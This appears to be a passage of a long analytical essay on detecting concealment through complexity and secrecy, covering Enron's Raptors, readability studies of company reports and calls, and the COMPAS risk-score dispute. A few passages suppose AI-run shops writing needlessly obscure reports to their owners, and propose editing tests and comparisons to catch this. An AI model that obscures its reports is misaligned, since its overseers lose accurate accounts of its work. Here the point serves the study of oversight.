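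A layer can fail the test without being concealment, because companies may lawfully arrange their affairs to improve their accounts. Knowledge at Wharton pointed out, while Enron was still in merger talks, that the rules let any company keep large debts out of sight in subsidiaries it owned no more than half of. The test does not rule out special-purpose entities, since one whose outside investors can really lose money passes. Kavanagh (2003) notes that many observers went further after Enron and concluded that legitimate finance should not involve such entities at all.

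An owner who can replay an AI-run unit's work could apply the test directly by leaving out an approval step or an intermediate ledger and checking whether anything other than the report changes.

### The evidence of purpose

Investigators needed records of what the people who built the layers knew and what they told others, because the layers' effects do not show what those people intended.

Notes taken at a finance committee meeting in May 2000 describe the first Raptor as follows: "Does not transfer economic risk but transfers P&L [profit and loss] volatility." So its designers knew that it was not a real hedge, and the directors had at least a strong hint. The following month, according to minutes, Fastow told another board committee that Enron needed a second Raptor because its business units had used the first so heavily. The first Raptor had not yet hedged anything. In April 2001, Fastow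 told LJM2's investors that the Raptors' hedges put none of their return at risk, although Enron's accounts depended on LJM2 having capital at risk.

The timing of deals is also suggestive. Near the end of the third and fourth quarters of 1999, Enron sold stakes in seven assets to Fastow's partnerships, and it bought five of them back after the books closed. The partnerships made a profit on every deal, even where the asset seemed to have lost value. Powers and colleagues found some evidence that Enron had secretly promised to protect the partnerships from loss in three of these sales, but they also found plausible innocent explanations. One employee said Enron bought back its stake in a Brazilian power plant because it needed the board seat that came with it. Another said Fastow had told her from the start that Enron would buy back the stake if it found no other buyer. The committee could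 not determine who was right.

Enron and Talon also dated their hedges August 3, 2000, although they did not agree on many of them until mid-September. Avici, one of the companies in Enron's portfolio, reached its highest share price ever on August 3, and using that date let Enron offset nearly $75 million of losses. The innocent explanation is that a single date meant the accountants had to check the 3% rule only once. This explains why Enron and Talon used one date, but not why they chose August 3. They may have chosen it because the put option ended that day, but the committee found no direct evidence either way.

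Chewco shows why a broken rule can be poor evidence of intent. Enron had every reason to satisfy the 3% rule, and the committee could not tell whether it failed because of carelessness or somebody's private interests. The choice of manager is better evidence of intent. Fastow had planned to run Chewco himself until lawyers told him that Enron would have to disclose his role to shareholders. His subordinate Michael Kopper, who was too junior for the disclosure requirement to apply, took the job instead. Kopper and a friend later received more than $10 million on an investment of $125,000.

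Andersen's shredding of Enron documents is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Its staff destroyed large numbers of them in October and November 2001, as the SEC began its inquiry. The timing is suspicious, but the shredding doesn't show what the documents contained. A jury convicted the firm of obstruction in 2002, but the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge's instructions had allowed the jury to convict without finding that Andersen knew it was doing wrong. The ruling did not establish that the shredding was innocent, and no second trial settled the question.

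One Andersen memo survives in two versions. In the first, from December 2000, Andersen's local team recorded that it had consulted two partners in Chicago about the 45-day guarantee. The second, dated October 12, 2001, four days before Enron's announcement, adds that those partners had advised against it. Either the first version left out their warning, or someone changed the record to make it look better once trouble was near.

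### What it took to find out

In August 2001 an Enron accountant, Sherron Watkins, warned the chairman, Kenneth Lay, that the company might "implode in a wave of accounting scandals". Enron gave the inquiry to Vinson & Elkins, a law firm that had worked on the same deals, and the two agreed that the firm would not question Andersen's accounting advice or examine individual deals in detail. The lawyers spoke to eight senior officers and two Andersen partners before they interviewed Watkins. They concluded that no wider investigation was needed.

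Powers and colleagues investigated for three months. Their lawyers reviewed more than 430,000 pages and interviewed over 65 people, but they could not compel anyone to talk, and Fastow and Kopper refused to answer most questions. They found the worst problems only by examining the deals with the help of outside accountants, a step Enron had excluded from the first inquiry.

Later investigators had more power. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations issued over 50 subpoenas and reviewed more than 350 boxes of documents. Neal Batson, an examiner in the bankruptcy case, spent about a year and a half investigating Enron's special-purpose entities. The *Final Report of Neal Batson, Court-Appointed Examiner* (2003), as summarized in the Los Angeles Times' *Enron Examiner Says Lay Is Liable*, concluded that Enron had used dozens of these entities to hide billions of dollars in debt.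 The Raptors and Chewco were therefore part of a much wider practice.

### Gladwell's case against the readers

In January 2007, soon after a judge sentenced Skilling to 24 years in prison, the journalist Malcolm Gladwell argued in the New Yorker essay *Open Secrets* that Enron had hidden less than people thought. He distinguished puzzles, which remain unsolved because somebody has withheld information, from mysteries, in which the available information may be inadequate, people may interpret it badly, or the question may have no answer (quoted in Larson 2007, *Puzzles vs. Mysteries*). Gladwell considered Enron a mystery. If he was right, much of its opacity would be what Burrell calls illiterate opacity, and the remedy would be readers with more skill at interpreting the information.

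Gladwell's best evidence is that some people did read Enron's disclosures well. Bayesian Heresy's *Malcolm Gladwell on Enron* (2007) reproduces the story of six Cornell business students who studied Enron for a class project in the spring of 1998, saw signs that it was manipulating its earnings, and advised investors to sell. Gladwell also cites the law professor Jonathan Macey, whom Econlib quotes as saying, "The truth wasn't hidden." Macey thought that Enron had come very close to complying with the accounting rules, and that analysts should have followed up on its strange footnotes. Powers and colleagues partly agree, since they reject the common claim that Fastow's partnerships were secret.

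The students, however, finished their project two years before the first Raptor existed, so they cannot have decoded it. Joe Nocera of the New York Times objected that no amount of reading would have exposed Enron's lies about its broadband business. Talking Biz News' *Nocera has a problem with Gladwell's Enron story* (2007) relays his example of a conference call in which Skilling left out his script's remarks about broadband's troubles. Accounting Today's *The 'Mystery' of Enron* raises a similar objection, citing illegal structures that Enron never disclosed and, according to prosecutors, secret guarantees against loss.

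After months of work, with expert help and access to Enron's files, the committee's members still could not tell which deals some of the disclosures in the footnotes referred to. This is the strongest evidence against Gladwell, because it shows that better-trained readers would not have solved the problem.

### What an outsider could have seen

A patient outsider could still have learned a good deal before October 2001, as the table shows. A proxy statement is the document a company sends to shareholders before they vote.

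| Sign | Visible from outside? |
|---|---|
| Fastow ran partnerships that traded with Enron | Yes, in the proxy statements |
| Enron put its own shares into the Raptors | Yes, in the proxy statements and footnotes |
| Raptor revenue exceeded Enron's whole profit for a quarter | Yes, by subtraction |
| Enron was betting against its own stock | Partly; it disclosed buying options but not that they were puts |
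| Enron bought back assets it had recently sold | Partly; it reported some purchases from LJM2 but not that it had sold LJM2 the same assets |
| LJM2 got its money back before the hedging began | No |
| Fastow had made more than $30 million | No |
| Enron and Talon backdated their hedges | No |

Enron reported about $60 million of revenue from the Raptors' hedges for the third quarter of 2000 and about $500 million for the full year. That leaves about $440 million for the fourth quarter, more than Enron's total pre-tax profit of $286 million for that quarter. But Enron also said the revenue offset losses on its investments, so a reader who trusted the hedges would have found the figure reassuring.

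Another visible clue was that Enron kept changing the wording of its claim that the deals were on fair terms from one filing to the next. Only insiders could see the drafts, where someone had written "need positive evidence" beside the claim. Insiders also knew how Enron had avoided disclosing Fastow's earnings. For one deal that ran over two years, Enron's lawyers justified the omission with a different argument each year, and one of them wrote to Fastow that the timing was "perhaps, fortuitous".

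The signs that outsiders could see in full would also appear at some honest companies with bad judgment, so they were only modest evidence of concealment. The stronger evidence was mostly in contracts, private letters and unwritten agreements. Still, the public filings contained enough information for investors to ask who would lose money if Enron's investments and its own shares fell together. An honest company with a real hedge could have named the outside party that would cover the loss.

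## Company reports: measuring how much complexity is necessary

Enron's investigators studied one company and could read its contracts. Accounting researchers have instead studied the public documents of thousands of companies, most of them presumably honest. This lets them estimate how hard a normal report is to read and treat only the excess difficulty as suspect. The method needs only those documents and a program that counts words and syllables. But the researchers had no drafts or emails showing what managers intended, so their evidence about motives is statistical.

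### Harder reading when results are bad

Li (2006), in *Annual Report Readability, Current Earnings, and Earnings Persistence*, scored 55,719 annual reports that US companies filed between 1994 and 2004. The score was the Fog index, a standard readability formula:

$$\text{Fog} = 0.4 \times (\text{words per sentence} + \text{percentage of words with three or more syllables})$$

The result is supposed to equal the years of schooling a reader needs to follow the text on a first reading, and a score of 18 or more counts as unreadable. The average annual report scored 19.4, while the Wall Street Journal editorials Li scored for comparison averaged 15.2.

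Companies with lower earnings filed longer reports with higher Fog scores, but the difference in Fog was tiny. Reports from loss-making companies scored about 0.16 points higher than those from profitable ones, equivalent to adding less than half a word to every sentence. Knowing a company's earnings hardly improved Li's prediction of its Fog score.

The link to future earnings was stronger. When a profitable company's report was hard to read, its profits tended to fade sooner. Li had expected the motive for concealment to show up here, because an annual report already states the current year's profit in figures, which unclear writing can do little to disguise. A manager who knows that a good year will not last has more to gain from writing unclearly.

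Both findings also have an innocent explanation. A company that has closed a factory, written off an acquisition and renegotiated its loans has more to explain than one that had a quiet year. A profit that came from an unusual event takes more words to describe than one from steady sales, and is also less likely to recur. Li tried to allow for this by adjusting for size, age, volatility, mergers and other features of the business, but these features, together with industry and year, accounted for only about 8% of the variation in Fog. Li conceded that the design could not easily separate obfuscation from an association between poor results and complex reports.

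In 1998 the SEC began to require plain English in prospectuses, the documents companies issue when they sell securities. The median Fog score of annual reports fell soon afterwards, mainly because managers' discussion of results became easier to read. The score rose again after 2002. If the rule caused the fall, some of the earlier complexity was unnecessary, though it could have come from habit as easily as from a wish to hide something.

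### What the Fog index counts

The formula is a doubtful measure of business writing. The invented sentence "Management expects the company to expand its operations" has eight words, three of which (37.5%) have three or more syllables, so it scores 0.4 × (8 + 37.5) = 18.2. The usual scale classes that score as unreadable, but any investor could read the sentence easily.

Loughran and McDonald made this criticism systematically in *Measuring Readability in Financial Disclosures* (2014). They showed that ordinary business words such as "company", "operations" and "management" account for most of the supposedly complex words in annual reports. Sentence length, the other half of the formula, is reasonable in principle but hard to measure in financial documents. They proposed using file size instead of the formula. They compared the file sizes of more than 66,000 filings with later movements in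 share prices and other signs of investors' uncertainty, as Quartz describes in *The fatter a company’s annual report, the shakier its stock price*.

File size avoids the problem with counting syllables, but it doesn't answer the objection to Li, because a company with more subsidiaries and more debts will file a bigger document even if it hides nothing. Loughran and McDonald came to think that the concept of readability was itself flawed. In *Textual Analysis in Finance* (2021), they argue that it leaves unclear what researchers are measuring, and that complexity would be a better target. Siano and Wysocki report in *Primacy of Numbers* that many earlier findings about readability largely disappear when researchers account for how many numbers a text contains.

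### Analysts' questions as a yardstick

*Linguistic Complexity in Firm Disclosures* (Bushee, Gow and Taylor, 2018) estimates how much complexity a business needs by studying quarterly conference calls. On these calls, the managers of a listed company present their results and then answer questions from analysts, who study the company for investors. The analysts are discussing the same business as the managers but have little reason to obscure it, so the paper uses the Fog of their questions as a benchmark for the managers' language. *Financial statement comparability and managers linguistic choices in conference calls* (2023) points out that annual reports repeat a good deal of standard wording from year to year, which makes them less suitable than calls for this purpose.

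The split rests on a regression, a statistical method for finding the formula that best predicts one quantity from others:

$$\text{Fog}_{\text{manager}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{Fog}_{\text{analysts}} + \sum_i \beta_i\,(\text{business complexity})_i + e$$

The measures of business complexity include the company's size, debts, acquisitions, research spending and restructuring charges. For each call, the formula predicts the Fog of a manager who runs such a business and faces such questions. Bushee and colleagues call the predicted Fog the information component and the remainder, *e*, the obfuscation component. The remainder is negative when a manager speaks more plainly than predicted.

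Bushee and Huang (2024), in *Do Analysts and Investors Efficiently Respond to Managerial Linguistic Complexity*, used the same split. A working-paper version covers 71,648 calls from 2006 to 2016. In that version, each extra point of Fog in the analysts' questions is associated with 0.341 extra points in the managers' answers. The average answer has a Fog of about 12.7. The table applies the 0.341 coefficient to three invented calls, assuming that the analysts' average Fog is 10, which makes the constant 9.3, and that the businesses are otherwise alike.

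| Invented call | Analysts' Fog | Expected Fog of answers | Actual Fog of answers | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 10 | 12.7 | 15 | 2.3 |
| Drug maker | 14 | 14.1 | 15 | 0.9 |
| Chip maker | 14 | 14.1 | 13 | −1.1 |

The retailer and the drug maker give equally complex answers, but the analysts' questions account for most of the drug maker's excess over the average. They account for less of the retailer's, so its answers are harder to excuse. Even so, in real calls the excess over the level predicted from the questions has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. If these excesses followed a bell curve, about 6% of all calls would be at least as far above the predicted level as the retailer's.

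Bushee and colleagues tested whether the two components matched their names by measuring information asymmetry, which exists when some traders know more about a company than others. Traders who fear dealing with someone better informed trade less, so each dollar of buying or selling moves the share price further. The researchers used the size of this price movement to measure the asymmetry. They expected complexity that informs investors to reduce it and complexity that obscures the business to increase it.

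More total Fog in managers' prepared presentations went with more asymmetry, while more in their answers went with less. After the split, a larger information component went with less asymmetry in both parts of the call, and a larger obfuscation component went with more. This is good evidence that the split captures a real difference, because a poor split would have mixed the components and blurred the contrast. *Linguistic Complexity in Firm Disclosures* (Arnold 2018), a summary for investment professionals, reports that the study covered 60,172 calls and that obfuscation reduced liquidity, the ease of trading a share, by as much as 12%.

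The split also helps settle the dispute over Li's findings. The complex language of poorly performing companies was partly obfuscation and partly information, so a manager with bad results who uses complex language may be obscuring, informing or both. Barth, Mansouri and Woebbeking (2025) provide further evidence that difficult language can inform. In US companies' calls from 2005 to 2019, they found that more financial jargon went with a smaller gap between the prices at which traders would buy and sell the shares. Both sides of these calls know finance well, so a technical term can be the quickest way to say something exactly.

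The excess also has some value as a warning. In the working paper, companies whose managers obfuscated more had lower earnings growth the following year, and companies whose managers gave more information had higher growth. But the relationship is far too weak to support a judgment about any single company. An excess of 1.5 points in the answers lowers forecast growth by only about 0.1% of the company's assets, while actual growth has a standard deviation of 5.8% of assets.

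### Where the split goes wrong

The main weakness is that "obfuscation" means whatever the formula fails to predict. In the working paper, the formula explains about 20% of the variation in managers' answers and 7% of the variation in their presentations. The rest includes personal style, nervousness, unusual events and anything else the business measures leave out. Bushee and colleagues reduced this problem by also comparing calls by the same manager, which removes the effect of a constant personal style. But a manager explaining a complicated lawsuit one quarter could still score badly for honest reasons.

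Analysts can also distort the benchmark by adopting managers' language. Suppose the retailer's manager describes shop closures as "footprint optimization initiatives" and the analysts start using the phrase. If this raises the analysts' Fog from 10 to 14, the retailer's excess falls from 2.3 to 0.9, although the manager is no clearer than before. Analysts also soften their questions with euphemisms because a blunt question might annoy the managers and go unanswered, according to research by Suslava reported by Chicago Booth.

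In the working paper, Bushee and Huang assume that analysts' questions depend partly on how managers behave. They expect analysts to ask more complex questions when a manager wants to inform them, and simpler ones when a manager tells them little. The information component then measures how much a manager has chosen to explain, which can differ from how much explanation the business requires.

The method cannot detect obfuscation that everyone practises. If every manager added two points of Fog to every answer, the constant in the example would rise from 9.3 to 11.3 and no company's excess would change. The average excess is zero by construction, so an excess of zero means only that a company is as obscure as its peers would be in the same circumstances, and all of them may be more obscure than they need to be.

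The Fog index also fails to detect concealment in plain words. An executive who says "We feel good about where we are" and moves on will score very low on it. It would not have detected Skilling's omission of broadband's troubles from Enron's conference call either.

### Why readers forgive complexity

According to a simple theory, a reader shouldn't need a baseline. Suppose companies have to tell the truth but can choose how complicated to make their reports. The best company will be as clear as possible, to avoid being mistaken for a worse one. Readers then know that a complicated report doesn't come from the best company, so the second-best gains by being clear too, and so on. In the end only the worst company has no reason to be clear. Economists call this unraveling, and they apply the same reasoning to companies that say nothing.

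In *Complex Disclosure*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2018) tested the theory in a laboratory at Harvard Business School with 294 people, who each played 30 rounds. In each round, a computer gave one player, the sender, a secret number from 1 to 10. The sender then chose a report length from 1 to 20. A report of length 1 stated the secret number. A longer report was a list of that many whole numbers between −10 and 10, which the computer generated so that they added up to the secret number. The sender therefore could not lie, but could make the secret number tedious to work out. The other player, the receiver, had 60 seconds to work it out. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when receivers guessed high.

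Nothing in this game requires a complex report, so the baseline for necessary complexity is zero, and senders who write long reports do so by choice. Senders still used reports of five numbers or fewer less than half the time. When the secret number was 1 or 2, more than 72% chose a report of at least 15 numbers, and most chose the maximum. When it was 9 or 10, more than 72% chose five numbers or fewer.

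Receivers did not allow enough for this. When reports contained 16 to 20 numbers, the average secret number was 3.6 and the average guess was 4.2. Some of the overestimation was unavoidable, because any wrong guess about a secret number of 1 is too high. But receivers also guessed too high when senders hid middling numbers, and senders profited from hiding both low and middling numbers. Players learned the secret number after every round, yet the senders' advantage persisted into the second half of the session. In similar experiments where senders could stay silent, receivers had learned from repeated feedback to be suspicious of silence.

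The players' stated beliefs make this more puzzling. After the last round, they estimated that the secret number behind the longest reports had averaged 2.5, which was lower than the true average. Only 12.6% of them overestimated it. They seem to have understood the senders' motives but failed to apply that understanding when reading the reports. Jin and colleagues attribute part of the failure to overconfidence, since about a third of those they tested thought they had done better on an arithmetic test than they had. Senders with a 7 seldom sent long reports, so a receiver who quickly adds up a long report and gets 7 should suspect an error, but an overconfident receiver trusts the sum.

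Experienced readers may do better than these players, none of whom was over 25. Bushee and Huang found that analysts lowered their earnings forecasts after calls with more obfuscation. In an experiment described by the American Accounting Association (2017), investors who received less readable reports relied more on outside information, which made bad writing less effective as a way to conceal information.

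### When complexity signals something bad

The experiment also shows how informative a complex report can be when honest senders don't need one. More than 72% of senders with a 1 or 2 sent reports of 15 or more numbers, but only about 10% of senders with high numbers did. The likelihood ratio is therefore about seven, compared with 1.5 for looking opaque in the invented example of AI-run units.

Suppose half of all senders, whatever their number, had to send long reports because their business was complicated, and the rest behaved as in the experiment. About 86% of senders with low numbers and 55% of those with high numbers would then send long reports. The likelihood ratio would fall to about 1.6 because many honest senders would look opaque too, as the honest AI-run units did. In a model by de Clippel and Rozen, which Jin and colleagues review, a sender's choice takes effect only some of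 the time, so a sender who chooses a clear message may send an obscure one by accident. This can create enough doubt about obscure messages to stop the unraveling completely.

Good companies may choose to be complicated. *Strategic complexity in disclosure* starts from the observation that some managers add complexity to give more precise information, while others add it to hinder investors. Jin and colleagues also review a model by Perez-Richet and Prady in which companies need approval from a certifier, such as a rating agency. In this model, even a good company may complicate its material, because the certifier may respond by lowering its standard for approval. An owner who hires an auditor can weaken this incentive by fixing the standard in advance and refusing to relax it for material that is hard to check.

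### A baseline for a firm with no human peers

An AI-run firm may have no comparable company with human managers, and the likely substitutes have the faults already described. The owner could compare five hundred AI-run shops with one another, but if they all run on the same model, they may share a habit of writing obscurely, and that habit will look normal. The owner's questions could serve as the benchmark instead, as analysts' questions do on earnings calls. This works less well if an AI assistant drafts the questions, because it may pick up the shops' phrasing or have learned the same phrasing in training.

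A more direct approach is to test how much of a report readers can do without. An editor from outside the shop cuts its report as far as possible. One group of readers gets the original, another gets the short version, and both answer the same questions about the shop's money, stock and staff. If the second group does as well as the first, the missing pages were not needed to explain the business. This test measures necessary complexity without comparing the shop to its peers, and an owner could afford to run it on a random sample of reports.

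Unnecessary pages are often just padding, so the owner should also compare good weeks with bad ones. Suppose the editor can cut a ten-page report on a profitable week to eight pages, and a twenty-page report on a loss-making week to nine. The loss needed slightly more explanation, as Li's critics would expect. But the removable share rose from 20% to 55%, which the need to explain a loss can't account for. If this happened over many weeks, the owner would have good reason to investigate what the extra pages were for. The editor would also need the shop's records, because cutting a report can't reveal what its writer left out.

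## Secret risk scores: what a refusal to disclose shows

An owner can have a report shortened, or compare it with other reports, only after the organization hands it over. Organizations often refuse, calling the material a trade secret. The owner then has little to go on except the refusal, which could have an innocent reason, a guilty one, or both.

COMPAS, a well-documented example of secret risk scoring, is a set of scores that estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. US authorities used it to assess more than a million offenders between 1998 and early 2018, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). Its developer, Northpointe (now equivant), would not publish the formula.

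### The Loomis case

In 2013 prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis with driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included three COMPAS risk scores, all of which put him at high risk. The judge cited the scores among his reasons for refusing probation and sentenced Loomis to six years of confinement and five of supervision.

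Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not check the accuracy of a score when Northpointe kept secret how it weighted the factors. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) allowed judges to consider COMPAS but not to use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required that judges receive written warnings, including one that the developer has withheld how the score works by claiming it is proprietary. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

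The Wisconsin court reasoned that Loomis could at least check his report's 21 answers about his record, such as his 12 previous arrests. It added that he and the judge had seen the same copy of the assessment. This was even-handed, but it meant that the judge understood the score no better than Loomis did. The two sides even disagreed about how COMPAS used a defendant's sex. Loomis's lawyers thought it counted as a risk factor, while the state said that COMPAS only compared each person with others of the same sex.

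The court was partly responsible for how little it knew about COMPAS. Northpointe, which sold COMPAS, had asked to file a brief on its history and accuracy, and the court refused without giving a reason. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who had voted to accept the brief, wrote that the judges had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers, and that "the court needed all the help it could get." But the brief would have been advocacy, and it might not have included the formula.

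Wisconsin had also adopted COMPAS statewide in 2012 without completing a study of how well it predicted reoffending there. New York had done one and found the accuracy satisfactory. Such a study needs only the scores and a record of who was arrested later, so the trade secret did not prevent Wisconsin from completing one.

### What outsiders worked out without the formula

The formula Northpointe kept secret could have been too complex to explain, commercially valuable, or defective. People who never saw it have produced evidence on all three possibilities.

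ProPublica (2016), a non-profit news organization, obtained COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request and checked who was later arrested. COMPAS had wrongly labelled black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants, and more often mislabelled white defendants as low risk. In equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe re-analysed the data and rejected the charge of bias. Another rejoinder, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, called ProPublica's statistics faulty. COMPAS's defenders pointed out that a given score meant roughly the same chance of rearrest for black and white defendants.

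Both sides' figures can be right, as an invented example shows.

| Invented example | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People scored | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Labelled high risk | 600 | 300 |
| Later arrested, of those labelled high risk | 360 (60%) | 180 (60%) |
| Later arrested, of those labelled low risk | 120 (30%) | 210 (30%) |
| Never arrested again | 520 | 610 |
| Labelled high risk, of those never arrested again | 240 (46%) | 120 (20%) |

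The label means the same thing in both groups, but a member of group A who stays out of trouble is more than twice as likely to have been labelled high risk as a member of group B who does, because more of group A falls in the high-risk band. A gap like the one ProPublica found therefore doesn't show that the formula treats race improperly, and publishing the formula wouldn't settle which measure of fairness should count.

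ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* says its reporters had accounted for different rates of reoffending. Their statistical test compared black and white defendants with similar records, ages and later arrests, and the black defendants still received higher scores. But to account for age, the reporters had to assume how the secret formula used it.

A second line of research tested whether COMPAS needed to be complicated. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, found that a simple formula using a defendant's age and number of previous convictions predicted nearly as well as COMPAS did with 137 facts. Justice Abrahamson had already cited a study in which a model using sex, age, age at first arrest and number of arrests did as well as COMPAS.

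Dressel and Farid also found that people with little or no expertise in criminal justice did as well as COMPAS. That result is less certain, because Lin, Jung and colleagues (*The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, 2020) reproduced it under similar conditions but concluded that algorithms can outperform people. The comparison between COMPAS and the two-fact formula does not depend on how well people predict.

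The company, equivant, replied in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that its risk assessment had "six inputs only". It said most of the 137 items served a separate assessment of what help an offender needs. It also suspected that Dressel and Farid had tested their formula on the data they built it from, which can exaggerate accuracy. That concern is fair in general but weak here, because a formula with two variables can fit few of the quirks of thousands of cases. Finally, the company took the nearly equal accuracy as confirmation that COMPAS worked.

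Some of the "six inputs" probably each combine several answers, since up to 26 questionnaire items feed the violence score. Even so, this reply makes it very unlikely that complexity kept outsiders from understanding COMPAS, because a formula with six inputs would fit on a page. The company had also shown that it could reveal details of the formula when doing so helped its case.

A commercial motive looks more plausible. Customers might not pay for a formula if they knew that two facts already in their files would predict about as well. Secrecy would then protect sales by keeping customers from learning this, as well as by keeping competitors from copying the formula. There is no evidence that Northpointe reasoned this way, and its customers were also paying for the needs assessment.

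### Reconstructing the score

*The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) is the most direct attempt to work out how COMPAS calculates its scores. The paper starts from a guide Northpointe wrote for practitioners, which presents the violence score as a sum of inputs, including age, each multiplied by a fixed weight. If the guide were accurate, each extra year of age would lower the score by the same amount.

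Rudin and colleagues tested this on people in Broward County who had no known record before their current arrest. These people should have the lowest possible score for their age, since nothing in their past could raise it. Their scores should therefore have fallen in a straight line with age, but the line was bent. The general score fell by about 0.056 points a year up to age 33, 0.032 from then to 50, and 0.021 after that. The bend was sharper on the violence score, where the yearly drop shrank from 0.205 points below age 22 to 0.025 above age 48.

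ProPublica's test had assumed that scores change with age in a straight line. That assumption understates how much being very young raises a score, so if one racial group is younger on average, the effect of youth can look like an effect of race. After removing their estimate of the age effect, Rudin and colleagues concluded that COMPAS does not necessarily depend on race. Northpointe's secrecy had probably hurt the company by leading its critics to a more damaging conclusion than the formula deserved.

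The reconstruction is uncertain. It is based on about 100 people for each score, and Rudin and colleagues had no data on drug use, work or education, which also feed into the scores. They acknowledge that only the designers of COMPAS could verify their hypotheses.

They also found people with long criminal records and surprisingly low scores, and could not tell whether someone had mistyped an answer, the software had miscalculated, or the scores were correct. This seems more worrying than the shape of the age curve, because secrecy can hide errors that the developer doesn't know about. *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*, a commentary on the reconstruction, mentions a Mr. Rodríguez, who was denied parole based on an erroneous score.

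Northpointe's answer survives in quotations in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020). The company called the formula in its guide a "clearly informal description" for practitioners, and said that transformations of the variables were beyond the guide's scope. Rudin and colleagues objected that the informal description was an equation, and took the answer as a sign that the age curve really was bent. They were probably right about the curve, but the discrepancy is poor evidence of concealment, because companies often simplify their manuals and Northpointe had no obvious reason to hide a bend.

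The company also said that every agency using COMPAS "already has full access to all risk variables, logic, scoring processes". If this was true in 2016, Wisconsin's corrections department could have found out how COMPAS used a defendant's sex, even though the state's lawyers could not tell the court. The company would then have kept the method secret from defendants and judges, but not from the agency that bought the score.

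By 2020 the company was trying to patent its model. A patent bars competitors from using a method for a time, but the inventor must publish it, so the company evidently thought it could protect the commercial value of COMPAS without secrecy. Outside testing has also continued, including a 2026 study, *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, which examined four years of scores at a New Mexico jail.

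Researchers needed no subpoena to study COMPAS. Using public records and some months of work, they showed that its scores were about as accurate as much simpler ones. They could not show why Northpointe had kept the formula secret, and nobody has produced evidence that the company knew of a defect and was hiding it.

### What silence reveals in theory

In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom worked out what buyers should infer when a seller stays silent and they can't see why. They assumed that sellers can disclose their quality for free and that buyers can check the claims. Every seller except the worst then has a reason to disclose, which is the unraveling argument that Jin and colleagues tested in their laboratory. By that reasoning, Northpointe's silence would have meant that COMPAS was the worst score on the market. This is hard to believe, because the argument assumes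 disclosure is free, and publishing the formula could have cost the company sales.

Robert Verrecchia added such a cost in 1983. Suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and buyers pay a silent seller the average quality of all silent sellers. Disclosure costs any seller *c*, perhaps because competitors learn from it. If everyone below some quality *t* stays silent, buyers pay a silent seller *t*/2. A seller exactly at *t* earns the same by disclosing as by staying silent, so *t* − *c* = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 2*c*.

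If disclosure costs 0.1, sellers with quality below 0.2 stay silent, so a buyer can infer that a silent seller's quality is low. If disclosure costs 0.3, the threshold rises to 0.6, and the silent group includes many sellers with above-average quality. A buyer who is told that a formula is a trade secret therefore has to judge how much disclosure would really cost the seller.

Ronald Dye considered a different obstacle in 1985. In his model, disclosure is free, but some parties have nothing they can disclose. For example, they may never have run the relevant test, or a contract may require them to keep the results private. The audience cannot distinguish them from parties who could disclose but prefer not to, so the latter can withhold information without being identified.

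Let *p* be the share of parties who are able to disclose, and suppose again that quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Those who are able will disclose if their quality is above a threshold *t*. The silent group then consists of everyone who is unable, with an average quality of 1/2, and the able parties below *t*, with an average of *t*/2. The party exactly at *t* must again be indifferent, so *t* equals the average quality of the whole silent group:

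$$t = \frac{(1-p)\cdot\frac{1}{2} + p\,t\cdot\frac{t}{2}}{(1-p) + p\,t}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad t = \frac{\sqrt{1-p}}{1+\sqrt{1-p}}$$

The share of silent parties who are hiding something works out to 1 − √(1 − *p*).

| Share able to disclose | Able parties stay silent below | Share of all parties silent | Share of the silent who are hiding something |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
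| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

If half of 1,000 parties are able to disclose, about 707 stay silent. These are the 500 who are unable to disclose and about 207 who choose not to because their quality is below 0.41. Most of the silent parties are therefore innocent, and a principal who accused them all would usually be wrong. The hiders still harm the innocent, because the audience values every silent party at 0.41, while the innocent have an average quality of 0.5. The hiders average only about 0.21, so they are overvalued by about 0.2 on average, an advantage they would lose by disclosing.

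When 90% are able to disclose, fewer parties stay silent, but about two in three of those who do are hiding something. This is because everyone below the threshold stays silent, while above it only those unable to disclose do. Silence is therefore 1/(1 − *p*) times as common below the threshold as above it, where *p* is the share able to disclose. This likelihood ratio is 2 when half are able to disclose and 10 when 90% are.

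In the model, whether an organization can disclose is a matter of luck, but an organization can arrange to have nothing to disclose. A developer that suspects its score is inaccurate can avoid testing it and then truthfully say it has no results. The principal can prevent this by requiring the test in advance. The audience must also draw the right inference from silence, and players in laboratory experiments learned to do this only with repeated feedback.

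### Confidential inspection

In both models, a principal can make silence more informative by offering a confidential inspection. An independent expert examines the material, promises not to pass it on, and reports only the answer to the principal's question. Competitors learn nothing, so the cost of disclosure falls. If it falls from 0.3 to 0.02 in Verrecchia's model, the cutoff below which sellers refuse drops from 0.6 to 0.04. In Dye's model, the offer lets some parties disclose who otherwise couldn't, provided their contracts allow a confidential inspector.

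An inspector could have recalculated Loomis's scores, checked the answers that went into them, and told the court how COMPAS used sex, all without publishing the weights. Northpointe would have found it hard to object on commercial grounds, since it later said that its customers already had full access. Refusing such an inspection would have been much better evidence of a problem than refusing to publish the weights.

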